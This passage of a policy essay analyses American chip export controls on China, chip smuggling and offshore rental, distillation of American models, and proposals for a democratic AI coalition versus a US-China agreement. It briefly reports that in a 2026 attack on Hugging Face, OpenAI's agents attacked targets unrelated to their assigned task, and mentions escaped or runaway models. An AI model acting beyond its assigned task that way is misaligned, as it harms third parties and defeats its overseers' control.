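| Distillation | Training a model on an American model's answers | Not clearly illegal |

### Chips and the machines that make them

The Trump administration does not allow Nvidia to sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, praised this policy in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, also urged the government not to allow sales of chips that come close to Blackwell, such as the H200, one generation older. Later that month, President Trump decided to allow H200 sales. The government still permits them case by case, according to Faisal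 (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but Nvidia has stopped selling them. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. Since the government already blocks Blackwell sales to China, the ban would mainly stop a president from offering the chips to Beijing in a trade deal.

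Export controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making the chips it can't buy. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and China cannot legally obtain them. Chinese factories still use older machines, which need foreign parts and repairs. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls, after which America would restrict their companies itself (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Negotiators have softened the bill a little, so ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of being banned from doing so.

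Neither bill was law on 9 December, but both were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The package also included the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sold abroad.

### Renting chips abroad

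Until recently a Chinese developer could lawfully get around the American chip ban. A company in Malaysia would buy the chips legally, install them there, and rent them to the developer over the internet. This was allowed because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, changed this in November 2026. A seller now needs a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, whoever the customer is, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify the end users,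 according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

It is too early to know whether the rule works. A Chinese developer could conceal its involvement by using a local company, and a data centre has little reason to ask who owns the customers that pay it. But the rule at least makes a common practice illegal without a licence, so investigators no longer have to prove that a chip entered China.

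### Access to models and distillation

American developers mostly decide for themselves whether to serve Chinese customers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China, and Chhabra said no other frontier developer had gone so far. Anthropic loses some sales because of the ban, but it also benefits by denying its competitors a useful research tool.

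Customers can get around such bans. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to query American models and have trained their own models on the answers. OpenAI and Google have also condemned this practice, a form of distillation. All three companies sell the models being copied, so they would gain from a crackdown, but their complaints could still be accurate. A former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has described distillation as a shortcut that saves developers from building their own training data.

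As of May 2026, Anthropic was still asking Congress to make clear that distillation on this scale is illegal, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on it. Even a clear law would be hard to enforce against a company with no American offices. Such a law might do more good by letting American developers share information about suspicious accounts, because a distiller blocked by one developer can easily move to another. Chip controls also help, since a developer needs a fair amount of computing power to train a model on the answers it has collected.

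### Evidence that the controls bind

The best evidence that the controls work is how little computing power China can produce for itself. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate is a forecast based on the two companies' product roadmaps, and it leaves out other chipmakers in both countries.

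Anthropic also cites a study's projection that if America tightens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. This figure is easy to mistake for the present gap, which is presumably smaller.

Chhabra described a much larger gap to the Senate, drawing on testimony by Commerce Department officials in June 2025. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and companies probably made about 100 times as many of them. Multiplying these figures suggests a ratio of roughly 400 to 1, whereas Huawei's 4% implies 25 to 1. Both estimates show a large gap, but they cover different years and companies, which hardly explains a sixteenfold difference between them.

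America's large lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it takes two and a half years to grow elevenfold. Yet the best American models are only six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers must be making up the difference, whether by using their chips better, copying American models or getting chips they are not supposed to have.

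According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies name the chip shortage as a chief constraint on their models and blame export controls. One executive at a large cloud company called the impact of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with these companies and chose which remarks to quote. The executives also want to buy American chips, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. But admitting that it may fall further behind is awkward for a company that sells AI, so the remarks deserve some weight. They deserve more weight than Chinese officials' claims that the controls are futile, because those officials would like America to drop the controls.

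### Evidence that the controls leak

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. The charges are unproven, but if they are accurate, this one scheme was worth slightly more than Nvidia's legal sales in China in its latest quarter.

Nvidia long denied that its best chips were reaching China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling them, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was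 investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Singapore has investigated whether servers shipped through it to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use software that can track its chips for government audits. Three days later, Huang told senators that Nvidia follows the rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. The announcement makes his claim only partly convincing. A company that earns money from every chip it sells has little reason to introduce such checks until it is under pressure, which is a good argument for the Chip Security Act.

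Offshore data centres may matter as much as smuggling. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, mentioned similar reports about Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

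Leaks in the controls help the side with fewer chips much more than they hurt the other. Suppose America has 11 units of computing power and China has 1. One more unit, smuggled or rented, would double China's total, though it equals only an eleventh of America's. The smuggling cases show that a modest failure of enforcement can undo much of the controls' effect. They don't show that the controls are pointless, because people would not take such risks for chips they could easily replace.

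### Whether controls build up Chinese chipmakers

Opponents argue that export controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that could buy from Nvidia would have little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips. If it has to buy from Huawei instead, its money pays for Huawei's next design, and its engineers find and fix the faults in the current chips. China might fall a few years behind as a result, but it would then have a chip industry that no foreign government could cut off.

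Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, through programmes such as Made in China 2025, and that Chinese chipmakers are still held back because they have no extreme ultraviolet machines and can't make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. The early spending shows that the Chinese government wanted independence anyway, but the controls still made a difference because they changed the behaviour of private Chinese buyers, who had been happy with Nvidia.

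Huawei's falling share is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Huawei could be building a serious industry even while falling further behind Nvidia. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year while Huawei's share fell from 4% to 2%, Huawei would still be producing 50% more than before.

The objection applies mostly to chip bans without equipment controls, which give Chinese chipmakers customers while leaving them free to buy chipmaking machines. Equipment controls limit what the chipmakers can do with the added revenue. Someone who takes the objection seriously should therefore either support something like the MATCH Act or oppose chip bans as well.

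### Jensen Huang's case

Huang has argued for years that America gains more by selling chips to China than by withholding them. He says the sales fund Nvidia's research and keep Chinese engineers writing software for American chips, which makes it harder for anyone to switch to other chips and gives America influence over how the rest of the world builds AI. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years.

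Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed an earlier chip bill from the defence package, according to The Business Times. Senator Jim Banks, who leads the AI OVERWATCH Act, told Huang that the company had spent $5 million on this effort. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of advanced chips. Neither company's argument should count for much just because of who is making it.

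Huang is right that the controls cost companies money. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. Nvidia loses less than it appears to when chips are scarce, because it can sell the same chips to other buyers. ASML has fewer other buyers for its older machines, which only China wants in large numbers.

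The argument about dependence is weaker. Dependence on American chips gives America leverage only if it is willing to stop selling them, which Huang opposes. Beijing also seems determined not to become dependent. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Chhabra argues that China's strategy is to free itself from foreign suppliers while making other countries rely on Chinese products. If so, China will buy American chips only until it can do without them, and will train better models in the meantime.

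Huang's argument is stronger for old chips than for new ones. A chip that is several generations behind adds little to what a frontier developer can do, but selling it can still take business from Huawei. The main disagreement is over how far behind a chip must be before its sale is allowed. The H200 is a difficult case because it is only one generation behind, and a developer with enough of them could still train a very strong model.

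America can also lose influence over its allies. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the MATCH Act goes "way too far", and that the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it if Congress passes it. The Dutch government is defending Europe's most valuable listed company, but it also objects to a foreign legislature giving it a deadline. The equipment controls depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, so using threats to get compliance this year could make the next agreement harder to reach.

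### What DeepSeek shows

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned almost as well as the best American ones. DeepSeek said that the final training run of the underlying model, V3, had used about 2,000 chips and cost less than $6 million. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped Chinese developers by forcing them to become more efficient.

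V3 was efficient, but it was a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules of 2022 and that the government banned from export to China a year later. The model is therefore better evidence of a loophole in the early rules than of what a developer can do without good American chips. The $6 million figure also left out earlier research, failed experiments and the price of the chips.

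Scarcity plausibly encourages efficiency, but efficiency may not make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose that American developers have 11 times as many chips as a Chinese rival, and that the rival gets three times as much from each chip. Its effective disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 11 to about 3.7, but returns to 11 if the Americans learn the same methods. They could learn many of DeepSeek's, because it published them. Anthropic adds that finding better methods itself takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. An efficient developer that kept its methods secret would be a more serious challenge, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

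DeepSeek's later models don't settle the argument. V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, close to the average gap since 2023. The gap should have closed if efficiency were overcoming the controls, or widened if the controls were becoming decisive. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. If the reports are true, the model is evidence that the controls are being evaded, not that China no longer needs the chips.

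Chhabra asks where the competition would stand without any controls. This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe the answer, so the case for controls is hard to disprove. A strong model built using only Chinese chips and no distilled data would be evidence against that case, but no developer has shown that its model meets those conditions.

### Hostility and China's own controls

The last objection is that export controls damage trust, because they give Chinese leaders reason to think America intends to keep their country behind whatever they do about safety. Those leaders may respond by rushing, retaliating, or treating any proposed limit on AI as another attempt to hold China back. When Congress moved to put the three bills into the defence package in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to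 global supply chains*).

The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports this objection. In it, the most care a leader can take equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 allow a care level of at most 0.6. If controls raise the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.8, care falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. If enmity rises only to 0.6, care rises to about 0.67. In this model, controls make people safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

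So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. On the day the remote-access rule came out, Trump left for Asia, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. But fear of a quarrel may have weakened enforcement, and controls that officials hesitate to use can provoke Beijing and still let the chips through. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Tang.

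On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

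China's commerce ministry says that one aim of the proposal is to prevent misuse, which could be true even if the proposal is also retaliation. Chinese developers often publish the weights of models with dangerous cyber abilities. American controls can't prevent this, but a licensing system would give Beijing a chance to stop it. Beijing seems unlikely to do so while open models are winning Chinese companies users around the world.

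## Pairing restriction with advancing democratic capabilities

Export controls may slow China's AI development, but they don't make the countries that impose them any more capable or careful. Some supporters therefore want to pair them with an effort to advance AI in democracies. Others think one of the two policies is enough, and some think combining them would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Four positions

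American arguments about technology exports usually treat restriction and advancing democratic capabilities as alternatives. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes "hawks" who want to keep the best American technology at home. They assume that it will always be better than anyone else's and that withholding it has few drawbacks. Their opponents want to "flood the zone" with American exports because they expect strict controls to encourage foreign competitors that may end up ahead. Jensen Huang makes much the same case for selling chips to China.

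Amodei wants democracies to restrict autocracies' access to advanced AI while building up their own capabilities. The Trump administration does some of both, since it blocks sales of the best chips to China and promotes American AI elsewhere. It has no binding safety standard for developers, which shows that a government can combine the two policies without one.

Some people support restriction for different reasons than the hawks do. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but rejects the adversarial framing and the commitment to racing.

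The remaining position is to seek an agreement with China first. Lifland would try to slow China down only if talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, in which case an agreement would not require much goodwill.

| Position | Who holds it | What it assumes |
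|---|---|---|
| Restrict and advance | Amodei, Anthropic | Controls work, and democracies will use a lead well |
| Restrict only | China hawks; Mowshowitz, for different reasons | Slowing China helps even if nobody speeds up at home |
| Advance only | Huang and other supporters of exports | Foreign customers will stay dependent on American technology |
| Neither; seek agreement first | Lifland, Roussel and colleagues | China would accept limits that both sides could check |

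### From the entente to the coalition plan

Amodei proposed an early version of pairing, called an "entente", in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology. Adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed.

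The argument for combining the two policies is that neither is enough alone. Restriction only delays a rival, because Chinese engineers can still improve their methods and build their own factories, and China would eventually pass democracies that stood still. If democracies advanced without restriction, rivals could distil or steal each new model and buy the chips to run it. Doing both should therefore give democracies a lasting lead.

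No country could hold that lead alone. The best chips need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, so any one of these suppliers could undo the controls. A coalition that kept its lead would gain time for safety work and could bargain with Beijing. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States leverage over AI governance, trade and much else.

In June 2026 Amodei set out what the coalition would do. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and coordinate their safety rules. They would use AI to defend each other, help poorer countries benefit from it, and cooperate on job losses. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

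The Decoder's title, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, is fair, given how much of the June plan is about weapons and supply chains. But the plan is milder than the entente. It omits the call to scale quickly and includes a request that members limit what they do to their own citizens. Three months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down.

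The United States gave potential members a reason for doubt almost immediately. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign users, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models everywhere. Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai describe the episode in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

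A Dutch hospital using one of these models would have lost access to it, even if the Netherlands had followed American chip policy closely. Allies that can't prevent such an order have access to the lead without any control over it. They also have a good reason to prefer open-weight Chinese models, which no government can switch off.

### What "advancing" covers

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the models' intelligence, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's ability to stay politically stable as AI changes its economy. The June plan adds defence and shared benefits. These forms of progress differ a lot in how much they would speed up a race, and the last column of the table gives a rough judgment of each.

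| What a democracy advances | Example | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Training a stronger model | Large; rivals have to match it |
| Adoption | Getting hospitals and agencies to use existing models | Small at first, though sales pay for the next model |
| Cyberdefence | Finding and repairing flaws in software | Small, if the finder does not keep the flaws for attacks |
| Exports to allies | Building data centres abroad with American chips | Moderate; earns revenue and takes customers from China |
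| Shared benefits | Approving AI-designed drugs jointly | Very small |

Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important front because it expects better models to lead to military strength and sales. But it warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. If so, a democracy could also gain a good deal from adoption without training stronger models. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly electricity spread through factories suggests the same.

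Exports can also undermine restriction, as they did when Chinese developers rented American chips in Southeast Asia. A government that wants both exports and restriction has to decide which foreign buyers to trust, and it has to monitor more of them as exports grow.

### Advancing protection first

A narrower form of pairing would restrict the most dangerous technology and speed up whatever protects people from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as "differential technological development". He argued that even if nobody can stop a technology, people can often influence the order in which inventions arrive. A vaccine, for example, is much more useful if it exists before the disease spreads.

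Suppose American developers have a model that can break into power grids, China will have one in seven months, and grid operators need 12 months to repair their systems. The grids will be exposed for five months. America could close the gap by extending its lead to 12 months, which means slowing China down or moving faster itself. It could also help the operators finish in seven months, which would not speed up the race.

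Protective technology is also easier to share with a rival. When Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, Chinese users became safer too, and the United States lost nothing. The same is true of tools for detecting a new virus or checking that a data centre complies with an agreement.

The main difficulty is that protective and dangerous abilities often come together. The improvements that helped Mythos Preview find flaws also let it write attacks. Someone who says defenders need the best model can therefore justify almost any amount of progress. But the software developers who had to repair those flaws needed more people and money, and a stronger model would only have given them more flaws to repair.

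In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute instead recommends going "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. He would hold back artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all mental work as well as people, until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. Regulators already require this for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards to protect themselves and could then press other countries to do the same.

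It has become harder to say which systems are tools. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their assigned task. Before then, a company would have called them tools. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for a general-purpose model, so Tegmark's standard would in effect ban the strongest ones for now. He accepts this, and thinks AGI would be worth waiting decades for.

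### Whether a lead gets spent on safety

Amodei thinks it is now worth giving up some speed to gain time for safety work. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to study the risks would have been like researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak to show the relevant behaviour. Current models show it, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

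This is more time than the present lead allows, unless China slowed down too. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to get from tighter controls would be just long enough, but only if the democracies used nearly all of it for safety. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028, "the lead is growing", so the democracies are apparently not using it up faster than the controls extend it.

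Lifland, who expects the safety work to take many years, criticises Amodei's November essay for seeming to imply that a slowdown at home could be enough without an agreement with China.

Companies have a mixed record so far in how they use their leads. Anthropic has delayed a release and a training run, but it and its main American competitors have also weakened their pledges to pause. Karpf points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and tells investors of a possible $30 trillion market. Shareholders who buy on those terms will expect the company to use its lead to win customers.

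A government could put export controls and duties for AI developers in one law. For example, the required wait before a new model helps to build the next one could grow longer as the measured lead over China increased. Developers would then have to spend part of any time the export controls gained on that wait. No pending bill combines the two, and the chip bills in the annual defence package contain no duties for American AI developers.

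Democracies can pair restriction with advancing their own capabilities and still slow down, as long as they mostly advance things other than model capability. A country can slow its frontier developers while its hospitals adopt existing models and its utilities repair their software. Export controls make slowing down easier because rivals take longer to catch up. But slowing down conflicts with the 2024 call to scale quickly, and Amodei seems to have resolved the conflict by giving up most of that call.

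### Which governments count as democratic

The case for a democratic lead assumes that democracies will not use AI as autocracies would. Amodei doubts that this restraint will happen by itself. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but an army of automated drones might not. American agencies can buy data about citizens from private brokers, and a capable model could infer a great deal about each person from it. Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, close the loophole that allows these purchases, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's.

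Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI system strong enough to dominate other countries would also give the few people who controlled it unprecedented power over their own. They think a race makes this worse because it encourages governments to build the system quickly and in secret, without asking the public. They conclude that a country racing to protect liberal democracy could well destroy it by winning.

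This is a strong argument against a secret government project and a weaker one against a coalition with several members, courts and competing companies. However, the coalition would need some way to discipline a member that stopped qualifying. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and Greece stayed in the alliance under military rule from 1967 to 1974. The other members could hardly expel the United States if it stopped qualifying, because it designs most of the chips.

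Critics also question whether authoritarian rule at home makes a state a threat abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it does not do so by itself. Anthropic can answer by pointing to Beijing's conduct, since it accuses Beijing of hacking governments and companies around the world and of exporting surveillance technology to other autocrats. This answer would be stronger if conduct were also the rule for membership, because democracies would then be judged by what they do with AI as well.

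### Whether pairing provokes China

Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He means to persuade Americans, but Chinese officials can read the comparison too.

Katzke and Futerman say that people who favour a race believe the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. They argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect an attack. A system that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons would threaten the rival's survival, so the rival might use cyberattacks or missiles against data centres before the system was finished. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win the race itself.

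This is a problem for Anthropic, which wants a long lead because a close race would make developers careless. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that a long lead is also dangerous, because a rival with no hope of catching up has more reason to strike. If both arguments are right, no lead is safe, which is why Katzke and Futerman favour an agreement.

The argument depends on premises that Katzke and Futerman assume without defending. If military strength grows gradually with AI, other countries can keep up well enough to deter an attack, and neither a desperate race nor a desperate strike makes sense. They also distinguish keeping a general advantage in technology from racing to superintelligence, so their criticism applies fully to the entente's aim of military superiority but hardly at all to selling software to allies.

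*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's best AI chips, and the less China is allowed to buy from them, the less it would lose if a war destroyed them.

Tegmark calls the entente a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both countries lose as soon as either one builds it. Tegmark thinks companies are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. A reader commenting on the essay identifies the crux as which outcome people fear more, permanent dictatorship or loss of control, since only those who fear dictatorship more will prefer to race. More evidence about whether developers can control their strongest models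 would help settle this, and the evidence so far is not reassuring.

Tegmark also says that the entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race, but this is too strong. In 2017, seven years before Amodei's essay, China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, doubts that there is a race to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), he argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is in such a race, and that American talk of one could start it. China's main AI programme, AI+, does focus on using AI across the economy. Even Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But Chinese companies are clearly trying to reach the frontier, and their government could take over whatever they built. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good reason to avoid announcing a race, but a weaker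 reason to assume that China would never join one.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what America needs to lead in and by how much. A slightly better model does not lead to military domination without factories, energy, engineers and allies. The question matters for pairing because having enough capability to deter an attack is a very different goal from having enough to dominate, and is much less likely to provoke anyone.

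### How much trust an agreement needs

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country most prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does.

The following illustration uses invented values. Suppose that each country values the outcome at 10 if both hold back and at 3 if both race. Racing alone is worth 6, because victory comes with a risk of war or loss of control, and holding back alone is worth 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 10p to it and racing is worth

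6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p

It should hold back if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Inspections could plausibly provide that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 12, racing would be better at every value of p, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections would then be useless without penalties. Katzke and Futerman, who expect the winner to lose control or lose its democracy, put the value well below 10. Someone who expects the winner to stay in control might put it above 10.

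Export controls change the two countries' values in opposite directions. Suppose a permanent American lead makes holding back alone less dangerous for the United States, raising its value from 0 to 2, and more dangerous for China, lowering its value from 0 to −4. Alternatively, suppose the United States imposes controls only if China races, and the controls lower the value of racing for China by 2.

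| Situation | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| No controls, either country | 43% |
| Permanent controls, United States | 20% |
| Permanent controls, China | 64% |
| Controls only if China races, China | 14% |

Permanent controls make restraint easier for the leader but harder for the follower, and an agreement needs restraint from both. They also harm China whether or not it holds back, so they give it no reason to choose restraint, whereas controls conditional on its conduct do.

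Goldstein and Salib recommend something close to this in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so America should use the threat of throttling to get one that binds both countries. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In the illustration, that combination makes agreement hardest for China. Amodei's position is safer if China breaks its promises, because chips are difficult to take back, but Goldstein and Salib's gives China more reason to make a promise.

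Either way, each side has to be able to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman, writing in December 2024, were optimistic about this because they expected a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. That was a reasonable guess then, but it looks doubtful now because the companies that sell chatbots also train the strongest models, and an inspector would find both kinds of work in the same data centres.

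### Chinese and other outside views of the coalition

China officially rejects the coalition. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. The initiative also supports human control and international safety rules, so Beijing objects more to being excluded than to having standards. But an excluded country would say this whatever its intentions.

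Yao and Guo treat the coalition plan as business strategy. They argue that it brings Anthropic closer to an administration it has quarrelled with, and that mandatory tests would burden its smaller competitors. They also point out that Amodei's proposed ban on autonomous weapons applies only inside the United States, though the dangers extend beyond it. Amodei answers that democracies may need such weapons against an invader, and cites Russia's attack on Ukraine. This is a respectable reason, but it does little to reassure people in countries that the coalition regards as adversaries.

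Their commercial explanation is less convincing. Amodei's plan did not stop the government from shutting down two of Anthropic's models the next day, and a company seeking only profit would probably not ask to be kept out of the Chinese market.

The American writer Jordan Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the coalition would lack both verification and legitimacy. Its inspectors could see only what members were doing, and an engineered virus would not stop at members' borders. Developing countries, which often have weak hospitals and computer defences, appear in the plan only as recipients of benefits. Ryan would rather copy the nuclear treaties, which included rivals from the start, and give a body connected with the United Nations the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

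Ryan admits that inspections may be hard to agree on. In 2001 the United States walked away from a decade of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early. That is sensible, but it leaves open what they should do during the years this takes. Supporters of the coalition could see the coalition as the interim arrangement.

### The incident hotline and the Manchester Compact

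History suggests that restriction and cooperation can coexist. From 1949 to 1994 America and its allies jointly limited sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. During those years America and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed limits on nuclear missiles. But the two countries were limiting weapons that both already had in large numbers. America is now withholding the chips that China would need to become an equal in AI, the same technology the two would be negotiating over.

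The United States and China have made a small start on cooperating over AI. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements. The two match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives November as the date of the next talks.

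According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the idea came from economic officials, who met in New York before the summit and discussed early warnings of AI threats. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity as a promising subject, despite mistrust and American accusations of AI theft. Both countries' banks run on software with flaws that a runaway agent could exploit, so each country has a selfish reason to want a warning.

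America was already blocking sales of its best chips when the agreement was made, and within two months each government had announced new controls. Neither withdrew from the channel over them. This is decent evidence that controls do not rule out cooperation, but only cooperation that requires little of either government, since the channel does not limit what anyone builds or let anyone inspect what is built. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

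A hotline also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. An AI incident would be more awkward to report, because warning a rival that a model has escaped also reveals that the model exists and what it can do. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which incidents to report and how little detail a first warning needs. Practising with minor incidents would also help.

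Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. These aims overlap with the safety half of Amodei's coalition. The important difference is that the G20 includes both the United States and China, as well as large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia.

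The compact would not require America to drop its export controls, so a government could in principle join both it and Amodei's coalition. That government could join the coalition in restricting chip exports and exchange incident reports with the compact's members. This would answer part of Ryan's complaint, though the G20 leaves out most of the poorest countries and has no inspectors.

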